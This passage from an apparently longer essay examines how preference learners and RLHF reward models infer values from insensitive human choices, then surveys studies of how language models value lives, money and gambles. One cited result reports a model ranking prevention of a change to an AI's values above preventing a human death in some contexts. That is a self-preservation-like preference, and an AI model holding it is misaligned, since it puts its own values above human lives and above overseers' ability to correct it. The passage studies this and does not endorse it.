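Reflection could make people care more about numbers without making them value 200,000 birds a hundred times as much as 2,000. There is fairly good evidence that people become more sensitive to numbers when they see several quantities side by side, but little evidence that their valuations become fully proportional.

The polar bear experiment comes closest, since people would give almost twice as much for twice as many bears. But even a bounded utility function can be almost proportional over a range as small as a doubling. If saving n bears has a utility of n/(10,000 + n), saving 200 is worth 1.98 times as much as saving 100, although no number of bears has a utility above 1.

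The response seems to be weaker over a wider range. The Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause* describes another study by Hsee and colleagues, in which 101 wealthy business students could donate to support 70 doctoral students' research. Unit asking raised donations by more than 500%, or at least sixfold. If donors without unit asking gave the group about what they would have given one doctoral student, a sixfold rise for 70 times as many people is an elasticity of only about 0.4. The business students' budgets may also have limited their donations.

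When people choose between rescues, their budgets don't limit their answers, but the choices in Erlandsson's experiments don't show how much more people value the project they prefer. Teaching people to multiply doesn't seem to bring their judgments much closer to proportionality. In Coleman and colleagues' study of extinction risk, a lesson on expected harm didn't change participants' priorities.

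A more direct test would show people their own answers and let them revise any of them. Someone who had offered $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000 could make her answers proportional by raising the second to $8,000 or lowering the first to 88 cents. She might also stand by both. Unit asking encourages people to raise their answers because it starts with one person. Moche and colleagues suggest reversing the order, so that people value the group first and then one of its members. If people only want to be consistent, they should divide their answer for the group by its size. If unit asking works because thinking about one person makes people more compassionate, the reversed order should raise donations less.

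## What should a preference learner infer from these choices?

A preference learner is a system that works out what people value from their choices, ratings or comparisons. If one concluded from the bird study that saving 200,000 birds is worth hardly more than saving 2,000, it might let the other 198,000 die to save a few dollars. Whether it should draw that conclusion depends on why people gave those answers, which it can't tell from the answers alone.

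### From comparisons to rewards

Developers of language models rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every response a number, and then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. To get from choices to numbers, they usually assume that a person prefers a to b with probability

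P(a over b) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(r(a) − r(b)))).

Here r is the reward and β measures how reliably people choose the option with the higher reward. If β is 0, they choose at random. If β is 1, they choose the higher-reward option 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher and 95% of the time when it is three points higher. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

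The learner therefore infers the size of the gaps between rewards from how often people make mistakes. Suppose someone glances at pairs of rescues and tries to pick the one that saves more people. If they succeed 90% of the time whenever one rescue saves twice as many people as the other, every doubling adds the same reward (2.2 points if β is 1). The fitted reward is then logarithmic and has no upper bound. If they instead succeed 90% of the time with 100 lives against 200, 75% with 200 against 400, 63% with 400 against 800, and so on, each doubling adds only half as much reward as the one before. The fitted reward then never rises more than 4.4 points above the reward for 100 lives.

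This person may value every life equally but find large numbers harder to tell apart. The ceiling comes from assuming that β is the same for every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if β may differ between pairs, any values in the right order can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly. In the example, a reward of one point per life fits perfectly if β is 0.022 for the first pair, 0.0055 for the second and 0.0014 for the third. If the person never made a mistake, their choices would reveal how they rank the rescues but not how much more they value one than another.

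*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a system that only has to pick the best of several responses can use any reward that ranks them correctly. But a system that has to weigh a large gain in one place against small losses elsewhere, or a sure result against a risky one, needs a reward that also reflects how much better one outcome is than another.

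*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no method can always find the language model people like best using only judgements of which response is better. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the logistic model gives both improvements about the same reward. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, so they don't even show how often people would choose each one.

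Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people what they would pay for the better response, and they collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five people. This may work well for comparing a spelling error with a medical one. It is much less promising for large numbers of lives, because willingness to pay barely responded to the number of birds. Their method also treats a $5 answer as worth exactly five times a $1 answer and gives people a fixed total budget, which can flatten answers about large quantities.

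A learner may also be unable to compare two kinds of goods if it has seen only choices within each kind. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that if people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code, the fitted rewards don't show which of the two is worth more. Likewise, a learner can't infer how much money a life is worth if it has seen people choose between rescues and between sums of money, but never between a rescue and a sum of money.

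### What choices between gambles add

A preference learner can use gambles to infer how much more someone values one outcome than another, even when they choose inconsistently. Suppose someone can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a coin flip between saving 3,000 and saving nobody, and they choose each option half the time. Under the logistic model, an even split means the two options have equal expected utility for any β above zero, so saving 3,000 is worth twice as much to them as saving 1,000.

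*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) shows that a learner needs at least K sufficiently different gambles to find the utilities of K outcomes. Asking about the same three rescues a thousand times won't reveal the utility of a fourth. A learner that has never seen a gamble over a billion lives therefore has to extrapolate their utility from other gambles.

Inferring utility from gambles still requires assumptions about the person. In Khaw and colleagues' model of noisy number perception, for example, an even split of choices between two options no longer means that their expected utilities are equal. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) shows that someone who can turn to an alternative after a bad result looks less averse to risk than they are. A woman who could move back in with her parents might stake her savings on a business that she would otherwise avoid.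 An observer who didn't know about her parents would think her utility for money is less curved than it is.

### Three explanations for the same payments

Consider three explanations for the flat payments in the bird study:

- The value of saving birds levels off before 2,000.
- People value every bird equally but compress large numbers so strongly that 200,000 feels about the same as 2,000.
- People value every bird equally but pay for the act of giving, which feels equally good however many birds the gift saves.

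All three can predict the same answers, though the second needs stronger compression than a logarithm. Bayes' rule then shows what the learner gains from the survey. For any two explanations A and B,

odds after the data = odds before × P(data given A)/P(data given B).

If two explanations make the data equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the data don't change their relative odds. Suppose the learner starts with credences of 50%, 30% and 20% in the three explanations, and each gives flat payments a probability of 0.3. Multiplying each credence by 0.3 gives 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06, which are still in the ratio 50:30:20. More surveys of the same kind would also leave the credences unchanged, although the learner would become very good at predicting what people offer.

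Other observations could separate the explanations. The table gives what each one predicts in its pure form.

| Observation | Value levels off | Numbers compressed | Paying for the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to save 1, 10 or 100 birds | rise | rise | flat |
| Offers for 2,000 and 200,000 birds when pictures make the difference clear | flat | rise | flat |
| Saving 2,000 birds for sure or a coin flip to save 200,000, at someone else's expense and with the averages spelled out | sure rescue | coin flip | coin flip |
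| Offers after another donor has already paid for all the nets | nothing | nothing | about the same |

Suppose offers rise steeply when the researchers use the pictures. If this result had a probability of 5% under the first explanation, 60% under the second and 10% under the third, the learner's credence would fall from 50% to 11% in the first, rise from 30% to 80% in the second and fall from 20% to 9% in the third. A single well-chosen question would shift the learner's credences more than any number of repetitions of the original one.

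Real people may fit a mixture of these explanations. The large effect of comparison in the polar bear experiment counts against either the first or the third explanation on its own, but some participants may also have enjoyed giving.

### Can behaviour ever separate values from mistakes?

The problem with the birds is a case of a more general one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all their biases. They show that even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would fit that behaviour when combined with a suitable planner.

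The usual way out of such problems is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here, because several absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner just produces their behaviour.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants never to do what they do, and their planner always picks the worst option.

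They also show that one can take any sensible account of a person, reverse both the reward and the planner, and get an account that is about equally simple but in which the person wants the opposite of everything they want. They argue that a sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. An account of what these people want must specify how far this bias shifted each price, and explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

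Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational, that observation cannot supply. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational.

One reply is that the same reasoning would discredit physics. A physicist could explain the universe with initial conditions that list every event in history and laws that do nothing, yet simplicity serves physicists well. Another is that the complexity of a sensible account of human biases doesn't prove that a simpler account of human behaviour exists. This second point is fair, since Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex. But simplicity still can't distinguish an account from its reverse.

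The comparison with physics also fails when the learner has to act. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. Both theories make the same predictions, so an engineer could use either. Two accounts of a person's wants may also make the same predictions, but an AI could act very differently depending on which one it maximised.

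A learner can rule out the absurd accounts by assuming that people are usually trying to get what they want and are fairly good at it. That assumption doesn't help much with the birds, because each of the three explanations describes a fairly sensible person. To choose between them, the learner needs the further observations in the table or a more specific assumption about how people make mistakes.

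There may also be no hidden value to recover. Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* describes a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but switches to the Xi'an noodles when the menu also includes a less tasty noodle dish. The diner may have fixed preferences but unreliable access to them, or the preferences may be nothing more than these tendencies to choose. Models of the two possibilities use the same mathematics and predict the same choices. Similarly, a person might have a fixed value for each bird that $80 expresses badly, or might have no view about the birds beyond a tendency to say $80. Infante et al. raise the related objection that economists who correct people's choices for error assume those choices would be coherent if people made no mistakes.

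### Early attempts to model bias

Before these methods reached language models, researchers tried to build human error into preference learners for simple, mostly simulated worlds.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, specified possible biases in advance and inferred them together with the preferences. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a donut shop on the way. A learner that allows only for random mistakes would take this as evidence that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model also allows for the possibility that she overvalues immediate pleasures and doesn't foresee that she will. In another example, a person chose donuts twice and the cafe once, and the model still gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe. Human judges who saw similar routes also explained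 them by temptation. However, the model can find only biases that its designers included, so a designer who included time inconsistency but not insensitivity to numbers would learn nothing new about the birds.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases from data. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to rational or that the learner already knows what the person wants in some tasks. They tested this on simulated people moving around a grid. Acting on the learned rewards earned 86% to 90% of the maximum reward on average, compared with 80% when the learner assumed random mistakes and 67% when it assumed perfect rationality. When they dropped the starting assumption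 that people are close to rational, the figure fell to about 3%. Their neural network also planned poorly. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, it earned about 87%, while an exact planning method earned 98%.

A bias can even help a preference learner that knows about it. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that some biased people reveal more about their wants than perfectly rational people do. Rational people with different wants may all take the same safe route, while short-sighted people may take different routes depending on what they want. The paper modelled insensitivity to scale by replacing each reward r with log(1 + r), with extra weight on losses. This was the only bias tested that never made learning easier than it was with a rational person.

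They also found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping one's initial beliefs. Knowing the type of bias often helped even if the learner had its strength wrong. This suggests that if payments for the birds are flat because people compress large numbers, a rough model of that compression could be far better than treating the flat payments as random error around people's true values.

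### Trusting some comparisons less

More data does not remove a systematic bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which a bias raises the probability of choosing one kind of response from 50% to 53%. The effect on one pair is tiny, but if the bias recurs across many similar prompts, the reward model is likely to learn that this kind of response is better, and training then makes the language model produce more of it.

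Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, address this by giving each comparison its own β. A language model reads the prompt, the two responses and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which trust falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and a choice with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02 and has almost no influence on the reward model.

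Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 30,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. They simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on these choices with a fixed β gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time. With the adjusted β it was correct 68% of the time, compared with 42% before any training. The gain depended on how well the judge detected the bias. It was more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, and at most one point for the four on which the judge did little better than chance.

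Unlike these questions, "What would you pay to save 2,000 birds?" has no correct answer. Horter and colleagues mention insensitivity to scope as a bias, but people dispute whether a particular flat payment is an instance of it, so someone has to decide. The method will discount flat answers if the judge counts them as a bias, and will train the reward model to reflect them if the judge counts them as a preference. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a different technique, which reweights the training data to push a reward model towards a specified target, but someone still has to choose the target.

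Discounting an answer also doesn't supply a better one. In the simulation, a quarter of the choices were unbiased, so the reward model could learn from those. If nearly everyone gives flat answers about large numbers, discounting those answers leaves the learner with little evidence, and its conclusions about a million birds will depend on its starting assumptions. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but argue that it is acceptable where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally.

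### What happens at a billion lives

A learner that can't determine which explanation is right could keep several and average their utility functions, weighting each by its probability. For very large outcomes, the average depends less on these probabilities than on how the learner puts the utility functions on a common scale.

Suppose a learner is 99% confident that the value of saving lives stops rising at 10,000, and gives 1% credence to the view that every life counts equally. It must choose between saving 10,000 people for certain and taking a chance of saving a billion. To compare the two views, the learner could assign a value of 1 to saving 10,000 lives on both views, or assign a value of 1 to saving a billion lives on both, so that each view has the same range. The table shows what each view contributes to the credence-weighted average.

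| | 10,000 lives count as 1 | A billion lives count as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving 10,000: levelling-off view | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Saving 10,000: linear view | 0.01 | 0.0000001 |
| Saving a billion: levelling-off view | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Saving a billion: linear view | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Chance of saving a billion that is as good as saving 10,000 for sure | 0.1% | 99% |

On the first scale, the learner's decision depends nearly entirely on a view it considers almost certainly false. It would give up 10,000 certain rescues for a chance of slightly more than one in a thousand. On the second scale, the learner would refuse a 98% chance of saving a billion people.

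A preference learner can't tell from human choices which scale is right, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. The two views are rival descriptions of the same person, so the person never weighs a unit of utility on one view against a unit on the other.

On the first scale, lowering the credence in the linear view only raises the number of lives at which it dominates. At a credence of one in a million, the linear view contributes 0.1 at a billion lives but 100 at a trillion. An unbounded view with any credence above zero will dominate once enough lives are at stake, so the learner becomes reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense even if it assigns almost all its credence to people's utility being bounded. Giving both views the same range avoids this, but someone then has to choose the largest outcome. If that outcome is ten billion lives instead of one billion, a billion lives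 gets only a tenth as much weight under the linear view.

### Copy, correct, keep both or ask

The simplest policy is to copy people's choices. It overrules nobody, and it works fairly well for decisions like the ones in the data. But a system that copied the bird payments would spend no more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000, and it would reproduce contradictions such as valuing a set of dishes less than part of the same set. It would also apply a ceiling from a mall survey to decisions about millions of lives, which the respondents were not considering.

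A system could instead correct the choices by treating every bird or life as equally valuable. This is reasonable for someone who wants to save as many as possible and has misjudged the numbers. But for someone who gave $25 because that seemed a fair contribution, the correction would imply that they should give most of their income. At very large scales, it also commits the system to gambles with little chance of success that many people would reject even after careful thought.

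Keeping several explanations reflects the evidence more accurately and is often enough to make a choice. If two programmes cost the same and one saves 200,000 birds instead of 2,000, the larger one is better under two of the three explanations and no worse under the other, so the system can choose it without deciding which explanation is right. But if the choice is between saving 2,000 birds for certain and a 50% chance of saving 200,000, the explanations favour different options, and the system must again choose a scale.

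The system should ask in those cases. A person who sees both numbers, along with the odds and the average result, can say whether they really want the sure rescue. The system should also put a decision about a billion lives to the people responsible, if it can, rather than act on an extrapolation.

Asking people what they prefer can change their answers, though. In Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's study of Allais's choices, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, people disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also change what people say they value. A system that asks should therefore vary the wording, present the arguments on both sides, and give more weight to an answer that stays the same than to a first reply.

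## How do language models trained on human judgement value large quantities?

A language model learns from text people wrote and usually also from people's ratings of its answers, so it may pick up their insensitivity to numbers. Researchers have tested for this by asking models the kinds of questions that psychologists and economists ask people.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models two states of the world at a time, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a child from a terminal illness, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x) that best predicted the choices:

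P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a close relative of the logistic model that developers use for human feedback. One set of utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and the largest models' preferences ran in a circle less than 1% of the time.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people saved and fitted a curve for each country,

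U(N) = a·ln N + b.

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between their lives is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

The logarithmic curve often fitted very well, but this result can't show whether a model's utility for lives has a ceiling. A logarithm has no ceiling, and a bounded curve can look much the same over a limited range, as it can with happiness and income.

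The exchange rate also depends on how strongly the model responds to the number of lives. Suppose it picks Japanese over American lives 63% of the time when the numbers are equal. If doubling the number of lives raises an option's chance of being picked only from 50% to 54%, it takes ten times as many American lives to make the model pick each side equally often. If doubling raises the chance to 98%, 12% more American lives are enough. A rate of ten to one may therefore reflect a weak response to numbers more than a strong preference between nationalities.

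The lean towards some countries may come from forcing the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation*, a 2025 paper on cultural alignment, found that GPT-4o valued lives from different countries equally when it could choose a neutral answer, and ranked the countries only when it could not. Mazeika and colleagues partly allowed for indifference by averaging over both orders of the options. They noticed that models with no clear preference often pick the same letter in both orders, which averaging turns into an even split. But averaging doesn't remove a slight lean towards one country.

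*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) repeated the method with five models and 50 outcomes, but had the models choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, but for the median pair, the ratio of the two utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. With no task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing one death above preventing a change to an AI's values, whichever of seven world regions the death was in. When it was writing a school essay, it reversed that order for six of the seven regions.

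Models are still inconsistent when asked for amounts directly. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping one option for the other, but the answers were too far from this for any single utility function to summarize them.

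### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

If a model's fitted utilities represent goals, the model might do better work when the reward is an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these utilities predicted 94% of further choices on average. Three of the four sets of outcomes were numbers of lives saved (of people of various religions or nationalities, and of animals), and the fourth was government policies.

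The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

| What differed between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
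| Added plea to make a strong effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The plea for effort shows that the models had room to improve, and the harmful outcomes show that they didn't ignore what the sponsor would fund. But a model trained to do its best on any harmless task would produce the same pattern even if it ranked some outcomes above others. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So a model's utilities for lives may predict which option it picks but not how hard it works.

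### How good would twelve pounds feel?

The flattest curves come from ratings of feelings. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They fitted a curve in which the feeling is proportional to the amount raised to the power ρ.

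When each amount came in a separate prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37 for the nine models trained to follow instructions. The largest amount is 60 times the smallest, so its rating is about 4.5 times the smallest amount's rating at ρ = 0.37, and 4% higher at ρ = 0.01. A classic estimate of ρ from human choices is 0.88.

Some of this flatness comes from the upper limit of the rating scale. GPT-4o mini's fitted rating for winning £1 was already about 48 out of 50, which left almost no room for a higher rating for £12. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings for gains of £6 and more were at the very top of the scale.

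Marks and Vollberg tested two of the models in two further conditions. In one, each prompt included the model's own earlier answers. In the other, a single prompt listed all the amounts. The table gives ρ for gains.

| Model | Each amount alone | Earlier answers in view | All amounts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

When the models saw all the amounts in one list, their ratings were almost proportional to the money. People's valuations also respond more to quantity when they see several quantities side by side, but the evidence that they become fully proportional is much weaker. The models' near-proportional ratings may not reflect careful valuation. GPT-5 nano sometimes repeated the amount as its rating in this format, although removing those answers didn't change the overall conclusions. A second experiment, with percentage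 moves in a share price, gave the same pattern.

The models also chose between sure amounts and coin flips over the same range of money. If GPT-5 nano had maximized the expected value of its separate ratings, it would have taken a sure £1 over a coin flip for £12, because its fitted ratings are about 27 for £1 and 40 for £12. But GPT-5 nano and four other models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount. When the two were equal, most models preferred the sure amount. The models' ratings did not reliably explain their choices better than the amounts of money did.

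### Gambles worth up to $10 million

Researchers can offer models imaginary gambles of any size. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) used gambles with average payoffs of up to $10 million. Each gamble was a coin flip between half the average and one and a half times that amount. They measured how far below the average a sure sum could be while the model still valued it as much as the gamble. The last column follows from their figures if utility depends only on the prize and relative risk aversion is constant around that size.

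| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million | Relative risk aversion at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | about 8% | 0.6 |

Two smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, stayed within 4% of the average at every size. The other four became more cautious as the stakes rose, as Holt and Laury's participants did with real money. Their values lie on both sides of 1, the threshold for a ceiling on utility, and may change again for larger sums. The better outcome was never more than three times the worse one, so the models didn't choose between a large sum for certain and a chance of a vastly larger one.

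Mikaelson and colleagues point out that they can't separate a dislike of risk from a decline in the value of each additional amount of money. Claude Opus 5 gave reasons of both kinds when it turned down a riskier fund for a teachers' pension. It wrote that a shortfall would harm retirees, while the upside had "real but bounded value". However, a model's written reasons may not have produced its choice.

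Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse when choosing investments. Reordering the options or adding a clearly worse one could change how strongly a model preferred one investment. They also gave a model a chosen level of risk aversion by fine-tuning it (training it further on suitable examples). A model's caution can therefore reflect a developer's decision as well as what it learned from human text.

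### Rivers and trolleys

In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) gave six models a water-quality survey that researchers had already used with people in the United States. The models advised a household on whether to vote for a plan that would cost it between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote all 600 times in the first round, whatever the price. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, responded to price and passed every scope test that Alexander and Kling could score.

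Those tests required only that a larger plan not be worth less than a smaller one. For a household with an income of $75,000 a year, the estimates for Claude Sonnet 5 imply a value of $1,155 for one kind of improvement in the local watershed and $1,463 for the same improvement across a region about 25 times as large. That is an increase of 27%, or a scope elasticity of about 0.07. The increase for GPT-5.6 Terra was also 27%. The averages for people were $316 for the local watershed and $300 for the region, so both models gave much larger amounts and responded slightly more to the area. But for two other improvements, Claude Sonnet 5's estimates were slightly lower for the region than for the local watershed, which could be due to chance.

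A preference for nearby water can't fully explain such flat values. The estimate for an equally large watershed elsewhere was $462, so 24 of them plus the local one would total about $12,000 if their values added up. The household's limited budget could explain part of the gap, as it could when people answer.

In moral dilemmas, some models favour saving the larger number of people more consistently than humans do. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that Gemini favoured saving the larger number in both cases. The models agreed most when the prompt strongly suggested a numerical answer.

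Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared 22 models with 132 people. They added a description of the benefits of breaking a moral rule, vivid details of suffering, or a close relationship with the victim. Describing the benefits had the largest average effect on the models and the smallest on people. But the number of people at risk stayed the same, so the result is evidence about attention to consequences, not about how value grows with the number of lives.

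A model's answers can be hard to score even when the choice is between one life and five. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, a 2026 replication, GPT-4o gave 303 clear yes answers and 207 clear no answers to a trolley problem in 1,000 attempts. Of the rest, 436 were refusals under one coding method and 137 under another. Yes answers made up 30% of all attempts but 59% of the clear answers.

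### Where the flatness comes from

Human text is probably one source of the flat ratings. Marks and Vollberg also tested a base model, which had learned to predict text but had no later training to follow instructions or please users. Its ratings were also very flat (ρ of about 0.07). This result comes from one model and an earlier version of the prompts, but it suggests that feedback isn't needed to produce flat ratings. Feedback may still contribute to caution at high stakes. Mikaelson and colleagues consider both feedback and imitation of human caution as explanations, but their data can't distinguish them.

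The format matters, since the same model can give flat or nearly proportional ratings depending on what else is in the prompt. In Alexander and Kling's study, letting models reason before naming a maximum payment multiplied GPT-4o's answers by 2.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 2.8.

Models can also calculate an answer instead of making a judgement. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older OpenAI models came closer to the average payoff when they saw all the options together or reasoned first, and that newer ones were close to it in nearly every format. The models Huang and colleagues tested also seem to have calculated once the St. Petersburg game had a limit. A model that multiplies probabilities by prizes will look as if it has linear utility, even if it would value a billion lives differently when the prompt doesn't invite a calculation.

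None of these experiments tested for a ceiling by offering a choice between a sure rescue and a coin flip to save ever larger numbers of lives. Such a test would be easy to run, but a model's answer would need to stay the same when the context and wording changed before we could infer much from it, even about that model.

Flat ratings from a model are even weaker evidence about human values. The models in Marks and Vollberg's study rated small sums near the top of a limited scale, but when they chose between gambles, they valued money almost in proportion to the amount. Most also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, while people in a similar experiment rated the two about equally. If a model learned from the bird study to offer $80 for any number of birds, it would reproduce people's flat answers exactly, but no number of repetitions would show why the original respondents gave them.
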